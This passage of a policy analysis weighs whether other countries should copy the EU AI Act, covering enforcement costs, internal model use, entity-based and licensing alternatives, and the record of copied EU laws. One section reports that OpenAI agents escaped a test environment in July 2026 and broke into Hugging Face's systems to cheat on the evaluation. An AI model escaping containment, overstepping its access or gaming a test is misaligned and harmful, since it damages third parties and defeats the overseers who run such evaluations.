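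Fines are harder to adapt. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, which would equal 30 years of the company's profit in the country of 5 million. The company could leave instead of paying, and the regulator would know it. If the country based fines on local turnover, the company might treat them as a minor expense.

Companies have withheld AI products over regulation, though the known cases do not match this example exactly. In 2024 Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from iPhones in the EU. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* cites Apple's warning that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, could delay them. The features arrived in spring 2025, about five months after their American launch, while the law was still in force. Apple had an interest in blaming a law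 it disliked, so its explanation deserves some caution. Still, a country of 5 million people has reason to worry about similar delays if a company is willing to withhold features from a market of 450 million.

In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, which enforces a law modelled largely on the EU's, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. Meta responded by suspending its generative AI tools in the country. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta had agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. Brazil has more than 200 million people, and a much smaller country could not count on the same result.

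A developer's withdrawal from a country's market does not always remove the risk. People can still download models whose parameters are public, and a determined user can reach a foreign chatbot by disguising their location. The country might then lose the developer's cooperation while still facing some of the risk.

### Cost and self-government

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) makes the cost objection most forcefully. This Washington think tank generally favours light regulation of technology, and its funders include large technology companies. It argues in a report that EU-style digital rules drain scarce public money in poorer countries, divert companies from developing products, and favour Western firms that already know how to comply.

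The argument about public capacity is the strongest of these. ITIF reports that Kenya's data protection authority lacked 76% of the resources it needed for its 2022 to 2025 plan. In 2022 Cape Verde's authority issued more than 1,300 authorisations for sending data abroad and imposed no fines. An authority in that position spends its time on paperwork. If it also had to evaluate frontier models, it would have to compete for staff with the companies it supervised.

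ITIF's economic figures need more care. It cites a study that attributes a fall in output of 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018 to restrictions on data flows. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) only began to apply in May 2018, so neither it nor laws copied from it can explain what happened in most of that period. Another study found that after the GDPR, European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and their data became about 20% more expensive. This is better evidence, but it concerns a data protection law in a rich market and doesn't measure what the AI Act costs or what another country would pay to copy it.

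ITIF wrongly states that no EU company worth more than €1 billion has been created in the last 50 years, and attributes this to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. Draghi's threshold was €100 billion. ITIF's next sentence mentions Europe's "unicorns", which are start-ups worth more than a billion dollars.

Nagrath (2026), writing for ITIF in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, makes a related case from an American point of view. She notes that 7 of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the Act's compute threshold are American and only one is European, and she fears that the burden will help Chinese competitors. She does not estimate compliance costs and concentrates on fines, which she says could far exceed the revenue from the AI product involved.

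Her example supports this only in part. Microsoft had a turnover of $281.7 billion and earned about $13 billion a year from AI. The maximum fine for banned practices, 7% of turnover, would be $19.7 billion, well above its AI revenue. The maximum for general-purpose models, 3% of turnover, would be about $8.5 billion. That is less than its AI revenue but could still exceed what it earns from models alone, since the $13 billion includes infrastructure.

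Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington writes that start-ups must pay auditors and produce piles of documents before they launch anything, whereas Britain and Japan let companies release a product first and monitor it afterwards. This is true of only some start-ups. Most high-risk systems on the Annex III list need no outside assessor, and Almada reports the Commission's estimate that the high-risk rules will cover only 5% to 15% of AI systems. But a small company whose system is covered does bear the cost before its first sale, when it can least afford it.

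ITIF accuses the EU of "regulatory imperialism", arguing that other countries feel compelled to adopt rules they had no vote on. The GDPR gives this charge some support. It allows the Commission to declare another country's data protection adequate, which lets companies send personal data there freely. ITIF cites research linking these decisions to increases in digital trade of up to 14%, and complains that India, Kenya and South Africa adopted similar laws without receiving an adequacy decision.

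The AI Act has no comparable reward. A country that copies it gains no special access to the EU market, and its exporters must still comply with the EU's own Act. The charge of coercion is therefore weaker for AI than for data, but governments also have less reason to copy the Act. ITIF itself reports that India and South Africa have declined to follow it, which they could not have done if copying it were compulsory.

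A country that copies EU law also loses some control when the EU later amends it. Suppose a country had copied the AI Act in 2025, including the original deadline of August 2026 for most high-risk duties. When the EU postponed those duties in July 2026, the country would have had to amend its own law in a hurry or enforce a deadline that the EU no longer applied. The more closely a country follows the EU's text, the more often it will face such choices, and it has no seat in the negotiations over the EU's changes.

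Platform law raises the opposite worry, that the copying government may gain too much control. ITIF argues that rules like the Digital Services Act can legitimise censorship in countries with political instability and a fragile press. Kahn-Freund's test supports this worry, because a power to demand changes from a platform is easier to abuse when the president appoints the regulator and ignores the judges than when independent courts review its use.

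### Sharing the work

Countries can reduce many of these costs by acting together, as EU members do. Malta, with little more than half a million people, does not need its own team to evaluate frontier models because the AI Office does this for the whole EU. If ten countries of 5 million people formed a common regulator, each would pay a tenth of its cost. They would also have a stronger bargaining position. In the earlier example, the Californian company would have €200 million of yearly profit to lose and could meet a single set of requirements for €25 million.

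ITIF also recommends regional cooperation, but in a looser form. Its model is an arrangement among privacy authorities in Asia and the Pacific, whose members include Australia, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico and the United States. Membership is voluntary, and authorities set their own priorities and can ask one another for help. ITIF also mentions West African work on a pact for ethical AI and a declaration on AI that 17 countries signed in Cartagena.

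These arrangements cost little to run and respect national differences, but exchanging information does not give anyone the power to fine a developer or keep a model off the market. Governments would have to give a regional body that power over companies in their territory. EU members took decades to do this, and most other regions have not tried. Pooled enforcement may therefore be the most useful European institution to copy, though it is also one of the hardest.

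Governments have less to do if they recognise foreign assessments. Under mutual recognition agreements, laboratories in one country can already test many products against the rules of another. Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessment bodies outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. A country copying the EU model could likewise accept European certificates for high-risk systems, so it would not need to build its own testing industry.

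Frontier models have no such certificates, so the importing country would have to rely on the developer's reports and whatever the AI Office could share. This would work best for dangers that are the same everywhere. A test of whether a model helps people make a nerve agent is as informative in Nairobi as in Brussels. But Kenya would need its own testers to check whether the model gives safe medical advice in Swahili, because test results in English or French are a much weaker guide to that.

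## The case that product rules miss the main risks of frontier AI

A third group of critics objects to the product safety approach itself, whichever country applies it. Product law applies when a company supplies something for a known purpose, and it guards against harms that can be estimated. These critics argue that the worst frontier risks may arise earlier, while the developer is training a model, testing it or using it internally, and may also come from abilities that nobody meant the model to have.

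A frontier model can do harm before it has any customers, unlike a toy that is still being designed. A thief could copy the model's parameters from the developer's servers. An agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as running programs, could attack another company's computers during a test. The developer could also use the model to design its successors while staff check less and less of what it does.

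A manufacturer can list a teddy bear's hazards because it chose the eyes and the stuffing. Large models acquire much of their behaviour from training data without anyone designing it, which Gstrein and colleagues call "emergence". A developer therefore finds out what its model can do mostly by testing it, and some of those tests are risky.

Developers often use a model for months before they sell it, so a regulator that waits for the sale sees the most capable models only after developers have been using them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that, in early 2026, developers' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

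Critics worry most about companies using AI internally for AI research. In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Some researchers fear that models that help build better models could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the result. This remains speculative, but such a process could advance far inside a company before it sells any of the resulting models.

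### Internal use in the text of the AI Act

The AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use, unlike California's law on frontier developers. Pistillo, whose chapter covers the subject in the most detail, calls it an open question whether the Act applies to it.

Critics rely mainly on Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo replies that the exclusion ends when internal use begins, because using a finished system is different from developing it. He admits it is unclear exactly which earlier activities the article exempts.

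His argument is strongest for AI systems. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union". If the Californian company from the earlier examples gives an internal coding agent to its engineers in Dublin, it has arguably put the agent into service. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so it might apply even if the agent ran in California and only its results went to Dublin. But the company would have few duties for the agent as a system, because writing code is not one of the Act's high-risk purposes. The duties that address frontier risk apply to the model inside the agent.

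The Act's rules for models apply only once a model is placed on the market. Pistillo points to Recital 97, under which a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Most internal uses fit this description, because a model can do little until the developer connects it to tools and data.

However, the same recital exempts a company that uses its own model for "purely internal processes" if these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same test, treating a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo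 quotes only the words "internal processes" from this passage when he argues for a broad reading, but the two conditions he leaves out support a narrower one.

A company that sells models could hardly deny that developing the next one is essential to its business, but it might argue that the agent was merely convenient because its engineers could have managed without it. The Commission has a further argument for the most capable models, because Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a recital can help interpret the articles, not override them, and the articles define the provider of a model as someone who places it on the market.

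A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He borrows a test from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a laboratory could train a small model to deceive people in order to study deception and remain exempt, but the exemption would not cover a model it built to speed up its own training runs. Pistillo concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because some scientific research is enormous in scale, such as the particle collider at CERN, and a discovery from pure research can end up in the next product.

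Defenders of the Act reply that its duties cover a model's whole life. In the European Commission's view, that life starts with the large pre-training run that gives the model its general abilities and includes any later training by the same provider, which must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout. If the Californian company sells a model and then privately trains it to be better at hacking, the duties therefore cover the private version too. But a new pre-training run produces a new model, and it is disputed whether the duties cover that model if the company keeps it private.

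The table follows an invented new model through a year.

| Month | What the company does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| December | Plans a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations | The Commission expects a notification within two weeks |
| January to May | Trains the model | Part of the model's life according to the Commission, but Article 2(8) excludes development before the model is on the market |
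| June | Tests it for dangerous abilities | The same conflict |
| July to November | Lets its engineers use it as a coding agent | Covered only if this use counts as placing the model on the market |
| December | Sells it in the EU | Covered |

If the company sells the model, the AI Office can ask how it assessed the risks in the months before the sale. If the company keeps the model to itself, it may never become a "provider", and the duties may apply to no one. The gap is therefore fairly narrow for a model headed for the market and much wider for one the company never intends to release. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

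### A test that reached another company

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that they did this to cheat on the evaluation.

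The harm began in a test, as the critics had warned it might. It did not involve a sale to Hugging Face or a customer misusing a product.

Before the attack, only the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models could have made much difference. One of the models was Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market, the provider's duties still applied during the test, because they cover a model's whole lifecycle. A signatory of the Code of Practice should also have determined that the model's offensive cyber risk was acceptable before continuing to develop or use it.

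For a model that had never left the company, Article 2(8) might have excluded the test from the AI Act altogether. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX. But the Act uses that term for a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape. Consumer rules did not apply because there was no consumer to mislead, nor did platform rules, because the evaluation was not an online service with millions of users.

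None of the layers could have stopped the attack while it was happening. Stopping it was the job of the two companies' security staff. The criminal law against hacking also applies to such attacks in principle, but it normally requires that a person intended the break-in.

After a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model with systemic risk, a signatory of the Code has five days to send the AI Office its first report. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, after the attack, and Stan counted 36 people in the unit responsible for using them. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not have relied on the Product Liability Directive to recover its losses and would have had to claim under a country's general negligence law.

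The AI Act was thus of some use both before and after the incident, at least for a model already on sale. Its use for an unreleased model would depend on how Article 2(8) is interpreted, which is unsettled.

### Rules for the developer

Entity-based regulation would avoid that question by attaching duties to the company. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for applying it to the large companies that develop the most powerful models. A company could be covered once its yearly spending on AI research and development passed a set limit. It would then have the same duties whether a model was in training, in a test or on sale.

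*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains the problems with using the model as the trigger for regulation. The frontier moves so quickly that any threshold is soon outdated. Thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed them, because much of these models' ability comes from a later stage of training. Developers are also working on models that learn continuously, so it may become hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

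This criticism applies less to the EU's rules than to most, because they count the compute from all stages of training and let the Commission designate models below the threshold. But someone still has to decide how much compute to attribute to each model. A company could train ten specialised models with 9 × 10^24 operations each, using nine times the EU threshold in total without any single model reaching it. A rule based on the company's spending would apply to all ten.

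A supervisor would check such a company roughly as bank examiners check a bank, by looking at its controls and staff rather than approving every loan. The supervisor could ask who may use unreleased models, how the company isolates its tests and who can stop an agent that misbehaves. A few rich companies would bear the cost to industry, and start-ups would pay nothing. The government would need supervisors who understand the work well enough to notice what the company has left out, and such people are scarce and expensive.

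The design is weakest where dangerous models can be built for little money. A small developer might train a capable model on the answers of a larger one, at a fraction of the cost, and stay below the spending threshold. Anyone can modify a model whose parameters are public. Large developers might also split into smaller companies, so the law would have to count related companies together.

### Approval before release

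The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, proposed a stricter kind of product law in *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on the work of the United States Food and Drug Administration. Developers do not currently need permission to release a model in the EU. Under the proposal, they would need a regulator's approval first. A planned release would trigger a review, in which the regulator would check the developer's evidence with help from independent evaluators.

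Medicines are easier to judge than frontier models because a drug company tests a stated dose against a named disease and compares the patients with others who did not take the drug. A frontier model has no single purpose to test it against, so the regulator would have to decide which harms to test for and how much risk to accept. It could start with a few harms, such as help with biological weapons, and leave the rest to other laws.

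Requiring approval before release could also lengthen the period of internal use that worries the critics. If each review took six months and the company finished a new model every three, the public would always be using a model about two generations old, while only the company could use the newer ones.

Medicines law deals with this by requiring a company to get clearance from a regulator before it gives an experimental drug to the first volunteer, usually years before it can sell the drug. An AI company would similarly need clearance before its own staff start relying on a model, or before it runs a test in which agents practise hacking. Approval required only before release would have done nothing about the July incident if the models involved had been unreleased.

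### Licences to train

A licence applies even earlier than approval of a finished model, since it concerns whether the company is fit to make one. Operators need a licence to run a nuclear reactor, and AI developers could likewise need one before starting a training run whose planned compute exceeds a set threshold. Inspectors would examine the company's security, test facilities and emergency plans, and could suspend the licence if these got worse.

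Of these designs, licensing would most clearly have applied before the July test, but it is less certain that it would have prevented the attack. An inspector could not have listed a flaw that the software's maker did not know about, but could have insisted that agents practising cyberattacks run on computers with no internet connection.

Licensing has the greatest drawbacks. A company would bear the cost and delay before it knew whether the model was any good, which would be easier for established developers than for newcomers. Licensing would also give a government the power to decide who may build advanced AI, and a bad government could use that power to reward its friends. It would not cover training in countries that required no licence, or models that reach dangerous abilities with less compute than the law assumed.

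### What product law can already do

Supporters of the EU model answer that Article 55, in the chapter on general-purpose models, already regulates how a developer works. The Code of Practice also covers internal use indirectly. Pistillo points out that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory's model report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The AI Office therefore receives an account of internal use, though perhaps only when the model goes on sale.

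Supporters can add that product law is sometimes very strict before release. EU aviation law, for example, regulates the company and its tests as well as the product. An aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate for each type of aircraft, and it normally also needs official approval as a design organisation, which concerns the company and its procedures. Before a prototype's first test flight, it needs a permit to fly, because a crash could harm people on the ground.

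Aviation's permit to fly shows that product law can deal with danger before a sale. It is a weaker defence of the AI Act, because the Act takes its method from the law on toys and lifts, which has no such permit. A country that wanted one for risky AI tests would have to borrow the idea from aviation and write it into its own law.

The layers also provide remedies that an entity rule lacks. A supervisor could fine the Californian company for careless testing, but the fine would not pay the hospital bills of the woman in Lyon whose chatbot gave her bad advice about her medicines. This is a reason to keep liability law alongside an entity rule, and the two do not conflict.

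How much the gap matters to a country depends on whether frontier developers work there. A country that has them can close the gap by making legal duties begin with the first large training run or the first internal use, whether or not a sale follows. A country that imports its AI could pass the same law, but it could not send inspectors into a laboratory in California. Its influence over the developer comes from access to its market, so the most it can realistically do is require the developer to report on internal testing and use before selling there.

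## What happened when other countries copied EU product, data and platform law

Governments outside the EU have been copying its product laws since the early 1990s, and their record can help test whether EU rules work elsewhere. Most of the published evidence, though, shows only that parliaments passed laws modelled on the EU's. That is much easier to find out than whether anyone used the laws or whether companies changed what they did because of them.

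### How a country receives foreign law

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard tried to measure whether borrowed law works. They suspected that how a country borrowed its law affects the quality of its legal institutions more than whose law it borrowed.

Berkowitz and colleagues examined the period, usually in the nineteenth century, when each of 49 countries acquired its first comprehensive modern legal order. Ten countries, including England, France and Germany, had largely developed their own, and the other 39 had taken theirs from abroad. They called a borrowing country "receptive" if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles.

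Japan counts as receptive because it adapted what it borrowed. Its reformers drafted codes on the French model, then switched mainly to the German one and left room for local custom. Australia counts as receptive because English settlers brought English law. Colombia counts as unreceptive because it copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, though it dropped the rule that the state must approve new corporations. Later in the century it made approval compulsory, after most other countries had relaxed the requirement. No reasons for either change appear in the legislative records. In all, 11 countries were receptive and 28 were not.

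To measure how well institutions worked between 1980 and 1995, the researchers combined five ratings into a single score, which they called "legality". The ratings covered the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and the risks of expropriation and of broken contracts. Their equation, with rounded figures, was:

legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if unreceptive) − 2.1 (if its law is of the French family) + 4.3 (if a member of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries)

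For Colombia, which was then outside the OECD, the predicted score is 16.7 − 3.0 − 2.1 = 11.6. It would have been 14.6 if Colombia had been receptive to the same French-style law. Receptive countries did about as well as those that had developed their own law. The researchers also estimated that better institutions would have raised Colombia's income per head in 1994 from $1,400 to about $3,785.

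The result held when Berkowitz and colleagues reclassified doubtful countries and when they used different ratings from 1997 and 1998. But it is weak evidence about copying a single EU statute, because the study compares whole legal systems, many of which arrived through conquest or colonisation, and measures the outcome about a century later. It is also hard to separate the effect of reception from the effects of wealth and stability, since only 4 of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21. Hong Kong and Singapore are both classed as unreceptive, although their commercial courts have an excellent reputation.

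The study is more useful for its practical advice, which is to borrow from a country with a similar legal heritage or else invest heavily in legal information and training before passing the law.

### Product liability: many copies, few lawsuits

Siegmann and Anderljung count more than a dozen countries outside the EU that used the 1985 Product Liability Directive as a model. Australia did so in 1992, and China, Taiwan, Japan, Malaysia, Indonesia and South Korea had followed by 2000. Russia, Israel and Quebec also drew on it. Thomas finds in *The Product Liability System in China* that the directive influenced Chinese law more than American rules did.

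The obvious alternative was American law, which was older and much better known. But American claimants sued more often and won larger sums, which worried governments elsewhere. The directive was also short and available in some twenty languages, whereas American liability law differs from state to state.

Several countries changed what they copied. The University of Sydney's *Product Liability* (2014) describes a 2008 Thai law that is much tougher than its EU model. A Thai consumer need only prove that normal use of the product caused harm, and the manufacturer must then prove that the product was safe. The law allows triple damages and has no express "development risk" defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. South Korea and Cambodia extended liability to some damage to business property.

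Reimann (2003), in *Product Liability in a Global Context*, called this a "hollow victory" for the European model. He found that in most countries the directive's influence had changed neither the kind nor the number of lawsuits over defective goods. The University of Sydney text reports the same of South-East Asia, where claims remained very limited despite the new laws.

Reimann's finding is weaker evidence against legal transplants than it looks, because the copies may have worked about as well as the original directive did inside the EU. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, a 2001 Commission report mentioned barely a hundred court decisions under the directive across all member states in 15 years. A later evaluation found at least 798 court claims between 2000 and 2016, or about 47 a year for the whole EU. The true number is probably higher, and many people settle out of court. Even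 so, Europeans who sued over a defective product usually relied on older national law.

Japan used its copy of EU product liability law more than most countries used theirs. Nottage (2007), in *Japan*, reports that claimants brought more product liability suits as access to the courts improved from the late 1990s, and that they won many of the suits they brought under the 1994 law. The University of Sydney's *Comparing Consumer Product Safety Law for New Markets and Technologies* (2019) adds that Japanese courts were still producing more decisions under the copied rule than Australian courts were. Both countries are receptive by the Berkowitz test, so that test does not explain the difference.

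Japanese court decisions from before 1994 may be part of the explanation. In a case about mercury poisoning in Niigata, the victims proved what had made them ill and how the mercury had travelled from the factory to them. The court presumed that the factory had released it unless the company showed otherwise. Judges with this experience already knew how to help a claimant who lacked inside information.

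The number of lawsuits also understates the effect of the Japanese law because, according to Nottage, government-sponsored consumer centres and industry-run dispute centres resolve many complaints before anyone sues. He thinks Japanese companies had to take safety much more seriously from the mid-1990s, though he attributes this partly to a run of recalls and the asbestos scandal. Elsewhere in the region, lawyers reported small but noticeable rises in claims and settlements after similar reforms. It is uncertain in any country whether liability law makes companies more careful. A 2021 review by van Rooij, Brownlee and Sokol found only limited and inconclusive evidence that it does.

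Someone injured by a chatbot faces the same problem of proof as the people of Niigata. But their opponent had its factory, records and money in Japan. A claimant in Kenya who sues a Californian developer may need documents from California, and then an American court's help to collect any damages. The 1985 directive also lacks the disclosure rules and presumptions of defect that the EU added in 2024. A country that copied the old text would have to update it before it was much use against an AI developer, and there is little experience yet of how the new text works in practice.

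### Product safety: a method that spread through trade

The EU's safety rules for toys, machinery, medical devices and pressure equipment have influenced foreign law, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. China introduced its own conformity mark, the CCC, in 2003. It resembles the CE mark, but China relied far more on compulsory certification by approved bodies, whereas the EU often lets manufacturers assess their own products. New Zealand adopted European conformity standards into its national law, especially for industries that export to Europe. It has no national safety mark, and its shoppers came to treat the CE mark as a sign of quality on imported goods.

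Türkiye has copied the method more closely than most countries. It entered a customs union with the EU at the end of 1995 and agreed to adopt the EU's technical rules for goods within five years. Turkish law now has essential requirements, conformity assessment, market surveillance and the CE mark. Some Turkish testing organisations are notified bodies under EU law, and the Turkish standards institute votes in the European standards bodies. A Turkish manufacturer can sell a washing machine in both Türkiye and the EU after a single assessment.

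Türkiye changed little of the text because the purpose was to have the same rules as the EU. In return it gave up some independence, since it must follow EU product laws that its parliament had no part in making. In its yearly reports, the European Commission rates Türkiye's preparation on the free movement of goods as good but criticises its extra technical barriers to imports. Berkowitz and colleagues classed Türkiye as unreceptive, partly because it had copied Swiss codes in the 1920s. Its experience with product safety suggests that a country with a poor score for its legal system as a whole can still operate a borrowed technical regime if its exporters need one.

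These cases are good evidence that the method can work outside the EU but poor evidence that it makes people safer, because Siegmann and Anderljung's examples cover laws and marks and include no injury figures. By 2019 Hong Kong, Macau, Malaysia and, in part, Singapore had introduced a general duty on suppliers to sell only safe products, like the EU's, but Japan had not. Yet Japan required suppliers to report accidents and even some near misses, published the reports, and enforced its mandatory standards for specific products better, according to the University of Sydney comparison with Australia, so a count of copied provisions would rank Japan too low.

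Türkiye's experience is more relevant to the AI Act's high-risk rules than to governing frontier models. Many of the manufacturers are Turkish, and inspectors can visit their factories. The companies want the certificate because it lets them sell in Europe. Frontier developers get no such certificate and already sell there.

### Data protection: 172 countries and a few strong regulators

Data protection is the most widely copied part of EU digital law. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 145 countries with comprehensive data privacy laws in 2021 and 172 in early 2025. These totals include EU members, and not every law follows the EU closely. In a 2012 study that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, Greenleaf checked 33 laws from outside Europe for ten features that distinguished the EU's 1995 directive from earlier international agreements. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven of these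 features, and 13 had at least nine.

Some of the credit for the spread of data protection law belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with more members than the EU, whose data protection convention dates from 1981. The EU's contribution was to reward countries with adequacy decisions, which make it easier for them to receive personal data from Europe. Japan strengthened its law, obtained an adequacy decision and then drew up its own list of approved countries.

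Countries did not always bring the rules they enacted into force. Of the 33 laws in the 2012 study, 28 limited the export of personal data, but the limits in Malaysia and Hong Kong had not yet taken effect. China's 2021 law gives people rights against companies, but the state still uses facial recognition and blocks online content. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude that China adopted only some of the EU's aims.

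Enforcement varies even more than the texts of the laws. The ITIF report showed that the authorities in Kenya and Cape Verde had too little money or spent their time on paperwork. At the other extreme, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Google and Meta a combined 100 billion won or so (then about $70 million) in September 2022 for using people's online behaviour to target advertisements without proper consent. A Seoul court upheld the fines in January 2025. In August 2025 the commission fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, almost 135 billion won after a data breach that affected about 23 million customers.

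The Korean commission has also dealt with a frontier developer, DeepSeek, which stopped offering new downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025 after the commission raised concerns about how it handled personal data. The app returned in late April, after the company revised its privacy terms. A regulator outside the EU had used a general data law to change a foreign AI company's conduct within about ten weeks. However, the changes concerned personal data, and the commission did not examine whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

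Poorer countries can also take action against large platforms, as Nigeria did. In 2021 its consumer and competition authority began investigating WhatsApp's new privacy policy. Some of the most criticised parts of the policy applied only outside Europe, so Nigerians were getting less protection than Europeans. In July 2024 the authority fined WhatsApp's owner, Meta, $220 million, partly for this unequal treatment, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. In a related dispute with Nigeria's data protection commission, Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. Meta later settled that dispute and kept both services available in Nigeria.

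Like Brazil, Nigeria has a large population, and a small country might not be able to dismiss the same threat. Fines also measure how active a regulator is, not how well companies comply. Still, data protection is the closest match to frontier AI among the laws that countries have copied and enforced. In both cases the regulated companies are few, large and mostly foreign, and some are the same. The main difference is that an official can check a privacy policy against the law by reading it, but needs specialist staff and access to the model to check a developer's claim about biological weapons.

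### Platform rules: Brazil and the use of an example

The Digital Services Act is too recent for many countries to have copied it. Brazil's Senate passed a bill on online disinformation, known as the "fake news bill", in June 2020, before the EU adopted the Act. By 2023 the lower house was debating a much revised text that would have required large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, in roughly the Act's sense of the term.

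Bueno and Canaan (2024), in *The Brussels Effect in Brazil*, studied the Act's influence on the debate over this bill. They found that Brazilians used EU law more as an example that strict rules were possible than as a text to copy. This helps legislators answer companies that call regulation impossible, and leaves them free to write rules that suit their own country.

The EU's example was not enough to get a Brazilian version of the Digital Services Act passed, so nobody can judge how one would have worked. Google and Telegram campaigned publicly against the bill, and opponents called it censorship. The lower house postponed a vote in May 2023, and its speaker set the bill aside in April 2024. Brazil then moved towards stricter rules by other routes. In June 2025 its Supreme Court widened platforms' liability for what users post, and that September the country adopted a law to protect children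 online.

There is better evidence that Brazil can make a foreign platform obey. In August 2024 the Supreme Court blocked X, Elon Musk's social network, after the company defied court orders and failed to name a legal representative in Brazil. X appointed one, paid its fines and returned in October. The court acted under Brazilian law, without relying on any rule borrowed from Europe.

The politics of platform regulation closely resemble those of frontier AI regulation, since in both a few rich foreign companies can lobby against a bill and appeal directly to their users. Enforcement differs more. A Brazilian judge who blocks X cuts off a service whose value depends on having many Brazilians on it, but a block would do little about a model whose parameters anyone can download, or one that its developer uses only internally.

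### What went with success

The table compares five of the copies. The entries are rough judgements, and "EU trade incentive" means how much European trade the country stood to gain by copying.

| Country and law | Local demand | Adaptation | Enforcer | EU trade incentive | Use in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, product liability | Strong, after pollution and drug disasters | Careful | Courts, with consumer centres | Weak | Regular, though with few lawsuits |
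| Türkiye, product safety | Strong among exporters | Slight | Established inspectors and testing bodies | Very strong | Extensive |
| South Korea, data protection | Strong | Considerable | Strong | Moderate | Extensive, with large fines |
| Nigeria, data protection | Moderate | Some | Small, but willing to act | Weak | Occasional, with one very large fine |
| Brazil, platform rules | Strong but divided | Considerable | None agreed | Weak | None, because the bill failed |

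Injured consumers in Japan, exporters in Türkiye, and regulators in South Korea and Nigeria all wanted to use the law. This fits the argument of Berkowitz and colleagues that institutions improve when people have a reason to use the law. There was demand for such a law in Brazil too, but its opponents were also strong, and a foreign example could not create a majority for it.

Adaptation seems to matter less than their theory suggests, at least for technical rules. Türkiye changed its copy very little and has used it heavily, while Thailand made large changes in favour of consumers, in a region where claims stayed rare. Adaptation may matter more where judges have to interpret broad terms than where engineers follow a standard. Almada points out that if many countries rely on the same regulatory concepts, they may all be vulnerable to the same social or technological change. Adaptation could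 reduce that danger, although shared concepts can also help countries learn from one another.

The most important condition for frontier AI seems to be an enforcer with staff and political support. Individuals can sue over an exploding kettle, but they cannot test a model for dangerous capabilities, so a public body has to do it or pay someone else to. Some of the money can come from abroad. The Commission helped to fund China's work on data protection law, and Almada mentions training foreign regulators as a way for the EU to spread its approach. A country could reasonably ask for such help before copying any EU rules.

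Trade with the EU explains why governments adopt EU rules better than it explains how well they apply them. Trade was decisive in Türkiye, and the prospect of easier data transfers encouraged Japan. A powerful trading partner can sometimes get the benefit without copying the law. The United States twice negotiated data transfer agreements with the EU without having equivalent privacy law, but the EU's Court of Justice struck them down in 2015 and 2020. Trade can also spread EU rules when companies that already follow them lobby for the same rules at home, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear example, a European environmental management scheme that became the basis of an international standard in 1996.

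Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, particularly since writers tend to choose countries where the law had some effect. Many of the 172 data protection laws may have had almost no effect, and few researchers would study a law that nobody uses.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A fair test would compare countries that copied an EU law with similar countries that did not, before and after the change. In an invented example, product injuries in a copying country fall from 100 to 80 per 100,000 people over ten years, while in a similar neighbour without the law they fall from 100 to 90. Half of the copying country's fall probably had other causes, such as better design, and the law might account for the other half. Countries around Asia and the Pacific copied the liability directive at different times between 1992 and 2000, which would suit this method well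 if enough of them had kept comparable injury records. Researchers would also need the number of claims filed and settled, because court judgments alone leave out most disputes.

The most useful figures for data protection and platform law would be each authority's budget and technical staff, the number of cases it opened against foreign companies, and the share of its orders that those companies obeyed. Researchers could then check whether companies changed the product or only the on-screen notice.

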